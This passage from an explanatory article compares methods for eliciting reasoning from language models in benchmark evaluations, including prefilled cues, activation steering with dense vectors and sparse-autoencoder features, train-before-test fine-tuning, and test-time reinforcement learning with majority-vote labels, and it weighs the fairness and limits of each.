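None of these methods gives the model a plan for solving the problem, but somebody still has to make several decisions.

Wang and Zhou used the "Q: … A:" format for most tasks but dropped it for arithmetic expressions, where it seemed unnatural. Both of Wang and colleagues' prompts without worked examples already ask for step-by-step reasoning. The cue raised Olmo's score from 42% to 78% when added to such an instruction, but this doesn't show what it would do with a bare question.

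CoT-decoding requires choosing how many first tokens to try, and power sampling requires choosing α, a block size and a number of rewriting attempts. Karan and Du found that accuracy on MATH-500 was fairly stable for any α of 2 or more, so the choice of α is less of a concern. But the number of first tokens tried can determine the result, as it did in the glasses example.

CoT-decoding must find the final answer in a reply before calculating a margin. For PaLM-2, Wang and Zhou added "So the answer is" to each reply and matched the model's continuation to text in the original reply. They also discarded replies that were empty, ran to the length limit or ended in a question mark. An evaluator who made different choices could select a different one of the same ten replies.

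Wang and colleagues chose their cues using 30 mathematics problems, and a different set of problems might have led them to choose different cues. On HumanEval, the cue for Olmo-3-7B raised its score from 50% to 70%, but the one for Qwen3-14B lowered its score from 86% to 83%.

As with a prompt optimiser, another evaluator can copy and vary all of these settings. The cue search is the most practical method because the evaluator runs it once and then needs only one reply per question. It is most useful for checking a low score from a base model. If a two-token opening raises the score by 30 points, the low score was weak evidence of what the model can do. Finding no helpful opening is much less informative, because the model may still improve with another method, as Llama did with worked examples.

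The methods also need more access than many developers give. CoT-decoding and power sampling require the model's token probabilities, and a cue requires the user to be able to write the start of the model's reply. Models that already reason by default have little to gain from these methods. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-14B scored 96.8% on MATH-500 with or without "Okay" at the start of its reasoning. A cue that the search had chosen for its base version lowered its accuracy by 7 points.

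## Steering the model's internal activations

Steering changes a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while it reads or writes. Unlike supplying an opening word such as "Okay", it leaves the text that the model continues unchanged. It also requires no request for reasoning in the prompt and no change to the trained model. Scores can still depend on how people write prompts, because researchers usually compare human-written prompts to decide which activations to change and by how much.

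### Layers and activations

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which every layer updates by adding to it. The numbers at a given layer are the token's activations there. The list after the last layer determines the ratings for the next token, so changing the activations at a middle layer can alter everything the model writes afterwards.

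A token's activations also depend on the text before it. The final token of a question therefore has different activations after an instruction to reason than after an instruction to give only the answer. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to bring about a behaviour.

### Building a vector from two instructions

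In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) used a five-step method to make steering vectors for step-by-step reasoning in two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

1. Collect about 300 questions. They took 72 from a short version of BIG-bench, 125 from MMLU and 100 from the GSM8K training set.
2. Give the model each question twice, once with an instruction to think step by step and once with an instruction to answer "immediately, without any elaboration".
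3. Record the activations at one layer while the model replies, and average them over the tokens.
4. For each question, subtract the "immediately" average from the "step by step" average. Then average these differences over all the questions.
5. Multiply the result by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at the same layer when the model answers new questions.

If ā(q, p) is the average activation for question q under instruction p, the vector is

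v = average over q of [ā(q, step by step) − ā(q, immediately)],

and steering replaces an activation h with h + cv, where c is the strength.

Suppose each list had only three numbers, and the differences for two questions were (0.6, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.1, 0.1). Their average is (0.5, 0, 0). The first number remains because it is positive both times, while the second and third cancel because they reflect something particular to each question. The average keeps whatever consistently separates the two kinds of reply. That should include reasoning, but it can also include layout, tone and stock phrases, and we can't tell from the subtraction which of these raises the score.

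Zhang and Viteri tried two injection schedules. In single injection, they added the vector once, while the model processed the prompt. In continuous injection, they added it at every token the model generated, at a much lower strength to avoid pushing the model too far. For Llama, they used layer 16 with c = 20 for single injection and layer 13 with c = 1 for continuous injection.

| Accuracy, in per cent | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | SAT mathematics | Average |
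|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, step-by-step prompt | 73.9 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, single injection | 79.2 | 64.2 | 81.2 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, continuous injection | 78.3 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B, step-by-step prompt | 50.7 | 49.0 | 60.8 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B, single injection | 51.4 | 48.2 | 66.6 | 38.7 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B, continuous injection | 48.2 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 51.4 |

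Steering did about as well as prompting, with an average lead of one or two points. Llama's five-point gain on GSM8K is more than chance would explain if the test used all 1,319 questions. The paper reports that steering beat prompting on all four benchmarks for Mistral, but that result uses whichever injection schedule scored better on each benchmark. Single injection beat prompting on two of the four, and continuous injection on three.

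The design also favours steering because Zhang and Viteri chose the layer and strength by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best, but used only one wording of the step-by-step prompt. Changing the trigger phrase moved an older model's score by far more than steering's average lead of 1.7 points on Llama, so that lead could disappear with another prompt. Zhang and Viteri don't say which questions they used for the grid search. If they used the test questions, the steered scores are too high for the same reason that a prompt optimiser's winning score is.

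The bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of an unsteered direct-answer score, without which we can't tell how much steering added. An instruction-tuned model may well reason without steering. In one of the paper's examples, four schools each send a girls' team and a boys' team to a tournament, with five players and a coach per team. Unsteered, Mistral worked out in a numbered list that each team has six people, then multiplied six by four and answered 24. With steering, it first added each school's two teams together and got 48, the correct answer. Mistral reasoned in both replies, so the steering vector wasn't what made it reason in this case.

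### Raising a single feature

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, did measure an unsteered baseline. They also chose their direction differently, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of components, called features, from a large dictionary. A penalty or limit restricts how many features it can use at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as computer code or a particular phrase, whereas each of the 4,096 original numbers may help represent many things.

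He and colleagues gave each model 1,000 training questions from GSM8K under two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for the answer without explanations. For each feature, they calculated

d = average activation under the step-by-step prompt − average activation under the direct prompt,

using only the first generated token. They took the features with the largest differences, raised them one at a time on training questions and kept those that consistently helped. In the final test, they raised the chosen features at the first generated token and then let the model continue normally.

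The size of the increase was a strength α multiplied by the feature's typical size. Because a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, He and colleagues didn't replace the activations with the rebuilt version. They rebuilt them with and without the increase and added only the difference:

h′ = h + [rebuilt(with the increase) − rebuilt(without it)].

For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, this difference is a multiple of the raised feature's fixed direction. So the sparse method also adds a steering vector, but the direction comes from a dictionary instead of from averaging whole lists of activations. Vectors made by averaging are often called dense.

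| GSM8K | Features raised | Direct prompt, % correct | Direct prompt with steering, % correct | Step-by-step prompt, % correct | Average tokens, steered | Average tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 83 | 234 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 53 | 268 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 357 | 400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 141 | 421 |
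| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 243 | 193 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 101 | 181 |

Changing one feature at one token raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 49 points. For the baseline, the model was asked to answer directly but not forced to. Its unsteered replies averaged 17 tokens, though, so most can't have contained much reasoning. Raising randomly chosen features instead gave an average score of 26.1% over ten runs, so the gain did not come from arbitrary disturbance of the model.

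The paper's summary says that steering a single feature matches or exceeds chain of thought, which overstates these results. Only the two Llama models needed only one feature, and both did better with the step-by-step prompt than with steering. Llama 3.3 70B made almost three times as many errors when steered (11.2% against 3.9%), but its replies were a fifth as long.

Steering also made the Qwen models reason even though their direct prompt included the switch that tells them not to think. When the prompt already asked for reasoning, raising the same features usually added little. Llama 3.3 70B went from 96.1% to 96.5%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 59.7% to 59.6%.

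### A steered opening

Steering seems to work largely by changing the start of the reply. On a GSM8K question that He and colleagues examined, Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first tokens without steering were a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 and 12. With steering, the most probable was "Let", a common first word of a step-by-step solution. When they raised the feature a few tokens later, accuracy fell back towards the unsteered score. Raising the top ten features instead produced longer replies, and the effect faded more gradually with delay.

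This is close to prefilling the start of the model's reply. If most of the benefit comes from making the model write "Let", an evaluator could get it by prefilling that word, without a sparse autoencoder. Comparing the two methods would show whether changing the activations adds anything beyond the word.

### Whether a token cap explains the GPQA scores

On GPQA Diamond, the step-by-step prompt appeared to make all six models worse. He et al. suggest that steering helps little there because the questions don't depend strongly on multi-step reasoning, but the reply lengths point to another explanation. The last row of the table shows a seventh model, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's long reasoning.

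| GPQA Diamond | Direct prompt, % correct | Step-by-step prompt, % correct | Average tokens, step by step (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7 | 20.7 | 423 ± 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.9 | 19.7 | 495 ± 41 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.7 | 15.6 | 508 ± 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.8 | 18.8 | 510 ± 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.8 | 26.2 | 291 ± 219 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.3 | 24.4 | 404 ± 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34.3 | 42.9 | 3,573 |

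Nearly all of Qwen3-4B's solutions to graduate-level science problems are about 510 tokens long, which suggests a 512-token limit, since solutions allowed to run to completion would vary widely in length. He and colleagues state no limit, so this is an inference, but the scores support it. Five of the first six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which would make sense if many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. The R1-trained model wrote about seven times as much as Llama 3.3 70B, and the step-by-step prompt raised its score by nearly nine points.

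So these results are weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help on GPQA, or that steering can't help there. With longer replies, steering raised the R1-trained model's score from 34.3% to 41.4%, although a seven-point gain on 198 questions is only suggestive. Steering also no longer saved text, since the steered replies averaged 3,742 tokens.

The same limit may have affected the Qwen models on GSM8K, where their step-by-step replies averaged 400 tokens or more. Qwen3-4B scored 61.1% with the step-by-step prompt, whereas an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 88.6% in another study when given only the question. If the limit cut off many of Qwen3-4B's solutions, it lowered the step-by-step score that steering matched. This is less of a concern for Llama 3.1 8B, whose solutions averaged 234 tokens, so comparing its scores of 73.3% and 79.3% is probably fair.

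### What the chosen feature represents

He and colleagues interpret the feature as a switch into a "reasoning mode" that doesn't depend on any one instruction. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with three other prompts, which asked the model to think carefully, explain how it got the answer or solve the problem carefully. All three activated the feature, sometimes more strongly than the step-by-step prompt did, and reached similar accuracy on GSM8K.

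This is some evidence that the feature isn't tied to the words "step by step". But the step-by-step prompt and the three alternatives all told the model to finish with a sentence beginning "Therefore, the answer is", and the direct prompt did not. A feature that responds to this formatting request could also pass the test. Repeating the test with the same request in every prompt, including the direct one, would rule this out.

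The feature is also fairly inactive during ordinary reasoning. He and colleagues recorded its highest activation in the first 20 tokens of each reply to 200 GSM8K questions. This averaged 0.10 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 with the direct prompt, and its correlation with the prompt was only 0.14. The standard deviation under the step-by-step prompt was 0.41, four times the average, so a minority of replies must account for most of the activity. Within each prompt, activation had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. Raising the feature's activation can start a chain of thought, but the model evidently starts most of its chains of thought without the feature.

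In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) raise more general doubts about such features. They selected features by how much more strongly they responded to reasoning text than to other text, then tried to disprove that these were reasoning features. In their main test, they took text without reasoning and inserted a few of the words that most activated a feature, such as three single words or one three-word phrase. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. Those features were responding at least partly to words such as "wait" or "but" that often appear in written reasoning.

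For the remaining features, Ma and colleagues had a language model write two kinds of counterexamples: non-reasoning text that activated a feature, and reasoning reworded so that it kept its meaning but no longer activated the feature. No feature passed all the tests.

Their theory offers a reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such words. Suppose that reasoning text always contains one cue, which has a fixed direction, plus a varied part spread evenly over m other directions. The autoencoder pays a penalty for every component it uses. The cue is large and always in the same place, so including it is worth the penalty. The varied part consists of many small pieces, most of which are too small to be worth including. If λ is the penalty and b the overall size of the varied part, the share of that part's squared size that survives is at most

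√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b).

With λ/b = 0.5, the limit is 48% when the variation is spread over 16 directions and 0.3% when it is spread over 144. This simplified calculation doesn't model how autoencoders train, but it shows how a method could keep the word "wait" and lose the reasoning around it.

He and colleagues found that raising their features improved accuracy on training questions, a check that Ma and colleagues' selection method doesn't include. Ma and colleagues also ran a small study in which steering barely changed benchmark scores. The two results may be compatible, since the large gains came from models told not to reason, and raising the features did little for models that were already reasoning.

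Whether a feature represents reasoning or the word "Let" may not matter for a score, because the steered model can solve the problem if it writes out a valid solution. The distinction matters when someone uses the result to argue that they have located the model's reasoning, or treats an active feature as a sign that the model is reasoning.

### Where the author comes back in

Steering removes the instruction from the final prompt. It also lets the experimenter reveal less about the solution than worked examples do, because a single vector used for every question can't contain the answer to any of them, and it seems unlikely to encode a plan as specific as finding a birth year and checking whether it is even.

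But the vector comes from a contrast between prompts that researchers wrote. The step-by-step prompt used by He and colleagues calls the model a logical reasoning assistant and lists three stages, from analysing the information to finalising the answer, while Zhang and Viteri's asks it to think step by step. Researchers also choose where to read the activations. Zhang and Viteri averaged them over the replies, so their vector may reflect the style of a written solution. For their own dense vector, He and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This excludes the style of the reply but makes the vector more likely to reflect the wording of the instruction.

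How much such choices matter is clearer from research on other behaviours. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about attitudes and personality, such as whether the model would accept a change to its goals. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or an answer already filled in. To compare two vectors u and v, they used cosine similarity,

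cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

The lowest values partly reflect a difference in where the researchers read the activations. They read them at the answer if the prompt already contained one, and otherwise just before the model would have answered. But vectors read at the same point also differed, with similarities ranging from 0.32 to 0.44 among prompts without a filled-in answer and from 0.25 to 0.86 among prompts with one.

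Steering also lowered the rating of the desired answer relative to the other answer on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the prompt type. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. A lower relative rating doesn't always change the model's answer, so the share of answers that got worse would be smaller.

On average, though, all seven types of prompt moved the model in the intended direction, and none was clearly better than the others. Braun (2025) discusses the same experiments at greater length in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and reports that behaviours which were easy to steer with one type of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better prompts can't make steering reliable for a behaviour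 the model represents poorly.

That is reassuring for someone who reports only an average, but less so for someone who wants to know which problems a model can solve, because the effects on individual questions agreed much less. For some pairs of prompt types, the correlation across questions was negative.

These results may not carry over to reasoning. Braun and colleagues tested one older model and measured how it rated two fixed answers, while the score on a reasoning test depends on everything the model writes before its answer. Researchers could test this directly by having several people write their own pairs of contrasting instructions, building a vector from each pair and comparing the scores on the same reasoning questions.

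Adding more questions makes the vector more stable but doesn't remove the influence of the instructions. Braun found that vectors built from 5 to 30 questions varied widely even under the same prompt type, while those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical, with a similarity above 0.99. By that standard, Zhang and Viteri's 300 questions were probably enough to produce a stable vector for their pair of instructions, but a different pair could still have produced a different vector.

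An evaluator can check whether a vector is likely to work before running a benchmark, without needing an answer key. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. The more their directions vary, the more they cancel when averaged, and the shorter the average is compared with a typical individual difference. In Braun's results, the individual differences were about twice as long as the average vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest.

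### Steering, prompting and training on the same syllogisms

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with chain of thought and fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. The models had to judge whether a syllogism's conclusion follows from its two premises. Models often judge whether the conclusion is plausible instead. For example, "All things that have fins live in the desert" and "Dolphins have fins" imply that dolphins live in the desert, but a model may reject this argument because its conclusion is false. Since roses are in fact flowers, a model may also accept the invalid argument that roses are flowers because roses and flowers both need water.

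The steering method is more elaborate than adding a fixed vector. Each of 2,780 English syllogisms has a partner in which letters replace the nouns, as in "All X need Y". For several middle layers, Maraia and colleagues trained a small network to look at the activations for an ordinary syllogism and predict activations like those for an abstract one. To answer a new question, the model reads it twice. The first reading gives the network what it needs for its prediction, ĥ, and during the second the researchers blend the prediction into the model's own activations:

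h′ = (1 − α)h + αĥ.

The strength α rises from zero at the start of the syllogism to its maximum at the end.

They scored the models on accuracy with a penalty for relying on plausibility:

score = accuracy × (1 − gap).

The gap is the difference in accuracy between syllogisms where plausibility points to the right answer and those where it points to the wrong one. A model that answers 95% of the first group and 65% of the second correctly has an accuracy of 80% and a score of 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%.

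| Penalised score in English, in per cent | No steering | Chain of thought | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 94.8 | 88.1 |

The last three columns use the same third of the data for testing, while the first averages over all three thirds. Steering did far better than chain of thought and about as well as fine-tuning.

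The comparison with chain of thought isn't a fair test of the two elicitation methods, because the steering networks learned from about 1,850 syllogisms with known answers and the chain-of-thought prompt included none. Maraia and colleagues tried only one chain-of-thought prompt, which told the model to be concise and finish within a few sentences, and they capped replies at 512 tokens. In some cases, the written reasoning repeated the original mistake. Given that all cows are mammals and some mammals are not birds, one model reasoned its way to accepting that no birds are cows, which is true but doesn't follow. A higher token limit or a few worked examples might have helped, but the results don't show by how much.

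Fine-tuning is the closer comparison because it used the same kind of labelled data. The near tie suggests that the steering networks work much like training the model. The networks learned to move the activations for valid syllogisms towards those for abstract examples that the model had correctly judged valid, and the activations for invalid ones towards those for examples it had correctly judged invalid. Unlike a fixed vector, a network that makes a new prediction for each question can add information to the activations about whether that particular syllogism is valid.

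One result suggests that this happened. Steering was supposed to make the model treat ordinary syllogisms like abstract ones, so its unsteered accuracy on the abstract versions should have been roughly the limit. But all six models scored higher on ordinary English syllogisms with steering than on abstract ones without it, by 4% to 17% in relative terms. Maraia and colleagues attribute this to the networks removing noise. The labels are at least as likely an explanation, because the networks' only targets were examples that the model had answered correctly.

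The result still shows that these models' activations contain enough information to judge most of the syllogisms. A simple classifier trained on the activations could tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones with about 95% accuracy in English. The networks also helped in languages they had not seen in training, so they had not simply memorised English phrases. The six models' average score rose from 47.8% to 85.6% in six widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, and from 52.0% to 68.4% in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. But an evaluator should report such a score as performance after training on the task, even though the model's own weights stayed the same.

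### Access, tuning data and damage

Steering requires reading and changing a model's activations, which outside evaluators can do only for models with open weights. Developers can steer their own closed models, but nobody else can check the result. The sparse method also needs a sparse autoencoder for each model. He et al. found existing ones for Llama and Gemma but had to train their own for Qwen.

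Every method here needs data for tuning. He et al. used 1,000 questions to find their features, then set a layer and strength for each model, with strengths ranging from 15 for Llama 3.1 8B to 70 for Qwen3-4B. Using the same setting for every model would probably steer some too weakly and others too strongly, but tuning each model separately raises the same fairness problem as optimising a separate prompt for each.

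Strong steering can damage the model. Maraia and colleagues measured how well their steered models predicted ordinary text. At the strengths that worked best (α around 0.4 to 0.6), perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by no more than 5%. At 0.8 and above, it rose by more than 10%. Accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU also fell as the strength increased, with larger losses in factual subjects such as geography than in formal logic. An evaluator who tuned the strength on syllogisms alone wouldn't see this damage.

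A step-by-step prompt that leaves the model enough room to write is usually the better way to get the highest score. It beat steering for five of the six models on GSM8K, even though a token cap may have lowered some models' scores. Steering is more useful for checking a low score from an open model that answers without reasoning, and some researchers use it to study what a base model lacks compared with its trained version. The following steps make sense for such a check.

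1. Have at least three people write their own pairs of contrasting instructions, with the same answer format in both halves of each pair. Build a vector from each pair and report every score.
2. Choose the layer, strength and schedule on questions that are not in the test.
3. Use the same prompt with and without steering, and include the score for a step-by-step prompt under the same generous token limit.
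4. Add a random direction of the same size as a control. If steering changes the first word of the reply, also try prefilling that word.
5. Run the steered model on an unrelated benchmark to look for damage.

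## Training every model on the task before testing it

An evaluator can also train the model on the kind of task in the test. Training only one model this way would make a comparison unfair, but training every model the same way may make it fairer, because developers have already prepared their models for popular tests to very different degrees.

Developers may prepare a model for a benchmark, for example by adding question-and-answer text to its training data or by choosing between data sets based on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". Unlike training on the test questions, these are legitimate ways to build a useful model. But they make it hard to tell a model that reasons better from one that has seen more multiple-choice questions, and outsiders rarely know what a model trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the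 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is more than 2,300 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it. Train-before-test likewise gives every model the same training on the task before testing it.

### Practice with worked examples

The original version uses supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers.

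1. Collect questions with answers that resemble the test but don't come from it.
2. Train every model on the same questions, including models that their developers have already fine-tuned.
3. Choose the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, using separate validation questions.
4. Test the trained models in the usual way.

The training has to continue until more would add little. Suppose training can add at most 20 points to a score, and one model has already gained 15 of them from its developer's training. Enough training adds 20 points to an unprepared model and only 5 to the prepared one, so both end up with the full benefit. If the evaluator stops too early, the prepared model keeps an unfair lead.

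Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They trained them on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. To compare models from before and after November 2023, they fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used to train the original model, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Models score at chance until log C passes the threshold c. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same computation.

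| Lead of newer models, in points | Before equal training | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | less than 1 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | less than 1 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | less than 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

To check that the method removes an unfair advantage, the researchers created one by training copies of the older models on the task data. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers gave the originals and copies the same further training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on both benchmarks. This is strong evidence for the method because the researchers knew exactly where the advantage came from.

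The leads that remained on MMLU-Pro and MATH may be due to training data that didn't match the test closely enough. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, for instance, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the newer models' lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 after training and was no longer statistically significant.

### Agreement between benchmarks

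If equal training leaves mainly differences in ability, related benchmarks should rank models more similarly afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the 61 models and 24 benchmarks described earlier. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 questions, which produced 1,464 trained models. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

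The rise in average τ from 0.52 to 0.76 means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order after training, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead of training the models raised τ only to 0.61.

Much of this agreement comes from large models beating small ones. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed on more than a third of model pairs. Train-before-test is therefore less helpful for choosing between two models of similar size, a choice buyers often face.

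Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with training. When training didn't help a model on one of the remaining benchmarks, they used the model's score from before training. Both decisions are reasonable, but they limit the results to tasks where this kind of training works.

### The choice of training data

Supervised training makes the score depend on the evaluator's choice of data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning data sets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the data set. Rewording a prompt changes the scores of current reasoning models by a couple of points at most, so an evaluator who trains a small model to avoid the effect of wording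 could introduce a much larger effect from the data.

Suitable training data may not exist. The AIME competition has no official training set, and doctors would have to write answers for medical benchmarks. Even an official training set can be a poor match for the test. Wang and Heckel note that the MMLU training set used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consists largely of reading comprehension, while MMLU tests knowledge.

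### Training on one answer and the model's own votes

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. It has two training stages, both of which use reinforcement learning.

1. In the one-question stage, the model answers the labelled question 32 times, and training makes the correct replies more likely. This repeats about 100 times.
2. In the voting stage, the model answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct, even if it is wrong, and training makes the replies that gave it more likely.
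3. The evaluator then tests the model on the same questions and marks it with the real answers.

For the mathematics benchmarks, the voting stage had 300 steps of four questions each, or 38,400 replies in total. In both stages, the reward r is 1 for a reply with the accepted answer and 0 for any other. The size and direction of the training signal for that reply depend on its advantage,

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

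calculated over the 32 replies to the same question. If 24 replies match the accepted answer, each of them has an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other eight has −1.73. If all 32 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

Each stage has a weakness when used alone. A model trained on only one labelled question learns the expected format but then overfits to that question, which limits its gains on the rest of the test. Training on votes alone requires a model that starts out good enough for its most common answer to be informative.

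On MATH-500, each stage alone helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with voting helping more, and using both worked best. But on a clinical benchmark with four possible conditions, voting alone made Qwen2.5-1.5B name appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies. Its accuracy was 25.0%, the same as a model that always names one condition. Once a diagnosis wins most of the votes, training makes the model give it more often, so it wins by a larger margin the next time.

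The method was much less sensitive to the choice of labelled question than supervised training was to the choice of data set. With three different labelled questions, accuracy on MATH-500 varied by less than one point. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the labelled questions all came from MATH-500 itself, apparently from its easiest level, while the supervised data came from four sources. Supervised training on three samples of 1,000 examples from one source would be a closer comparison, and accuracy would probably vary by less than 16 points.

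The method also made different benchmarks rank models more similarly. Across a range of open models, the correlation between scores on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

### The gap between base models and fine-tuned versions

Many research groups have fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported large gains in reasoning. In the published scores that Wang and Heckel collected, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After every model went through both training stages, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. The pattern was similar for 1.5-billion-parameter models and on AIME and OlympiadBench.

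The main exceptions were the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from solutions written by the much stronger R1. They kept a consistent lead after equal training. The test may have understated their lead, because Wang and Heckel limited replies to 3,072 tokens or fewer and these models tend to write long solutions.

Results for Llama 3.2 3B show why the size of the original gap needs caution.

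| Accuracy, in per cent | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after equal training | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuned version (Oat-Zero) | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

A score of 0.6% on MATH-500 probably means that the base model rarely gave an answer in a usable form. The fine-tuned version scored lower after the extra training than in its original paper, which suggests that the two tests used different settings. The scores behind the 27-point gap, like the Llama scores, came from earlier papers. Some of that gap may therefore have closed because Wang and Heckel used one prompt and one scoring rule for every model. The small gaps after training are better evidence because those scores all come from the same set-up.

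### A clinical benchmark

Wang and Heckel also tested models on MIMIC-CDM, a set of patient cases. The model receives the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, together with diagnostic criteria, and has to identify which of four conditions the patient has. For this benchmark, the one-question stage used four labelled cases, one for each condition.

Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% before training, worse than guessing, and 42.3% afterwards. MedGemma-3-4B, a Gemma model tuned for medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86%. After training, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored about as well as the doctors in an earlier study of the benchmark.

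Since four labelled cases can't teach much medicine, these results suggest that the scores before training greatly understated what the models could do with the information they were given. But the models practised on the same cases they were later tested on, and Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting only on MATH-500. The test also gave the models all the relevant information at once, whereas a doctor normally has to decide which examinations and tests to order.

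### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting can reinforce a mistake that a model makes often. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, describe a case in which 18 of 32 replies share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. The 18 wrong replies get the reward and an advantage of +0.88, while the correct ones get an advantage of −1.13. Training therefore makes the correct answer rarer and even less likely to win the next vote.

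Taking more votes doesn't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with two possible answers, the majority is expected to be wrong whenever each reply has less than a 50% chance of being right. If that chance is 40%, a vote among 31 replies is right only about 13% of the time.

Voting still usually improves average accuracy. Mehrish (2026) found in *CoRE* that it raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. But the harm from wrong majorities varies widely between models. Shen and colleagues compared voting alone with training on the correct answers to the same questions.

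| Accuracy, in per cent | Before training | After voting | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on AMC 2023 | 12.4 | 49.5 | 88.2 |

Wrong majorities barely lowered Qwen's score. Llama's 88.2% is partly inflated, because the model trained on the answers to its own test, but other evidence also suggests that voting held it back. After voting, at least one of 32 replies was correct on 50.0% of the questions, barely above the 49.5% for a single reply, so the model was giving almost the same answer every time, right or wrong. When Shen and colleagues instead used a separately trained checker that never saw the test answers, the figure for 32 replies was 75%. Voting had therefore stopped the model from solving many questions that it could otherwise sometimes solve.

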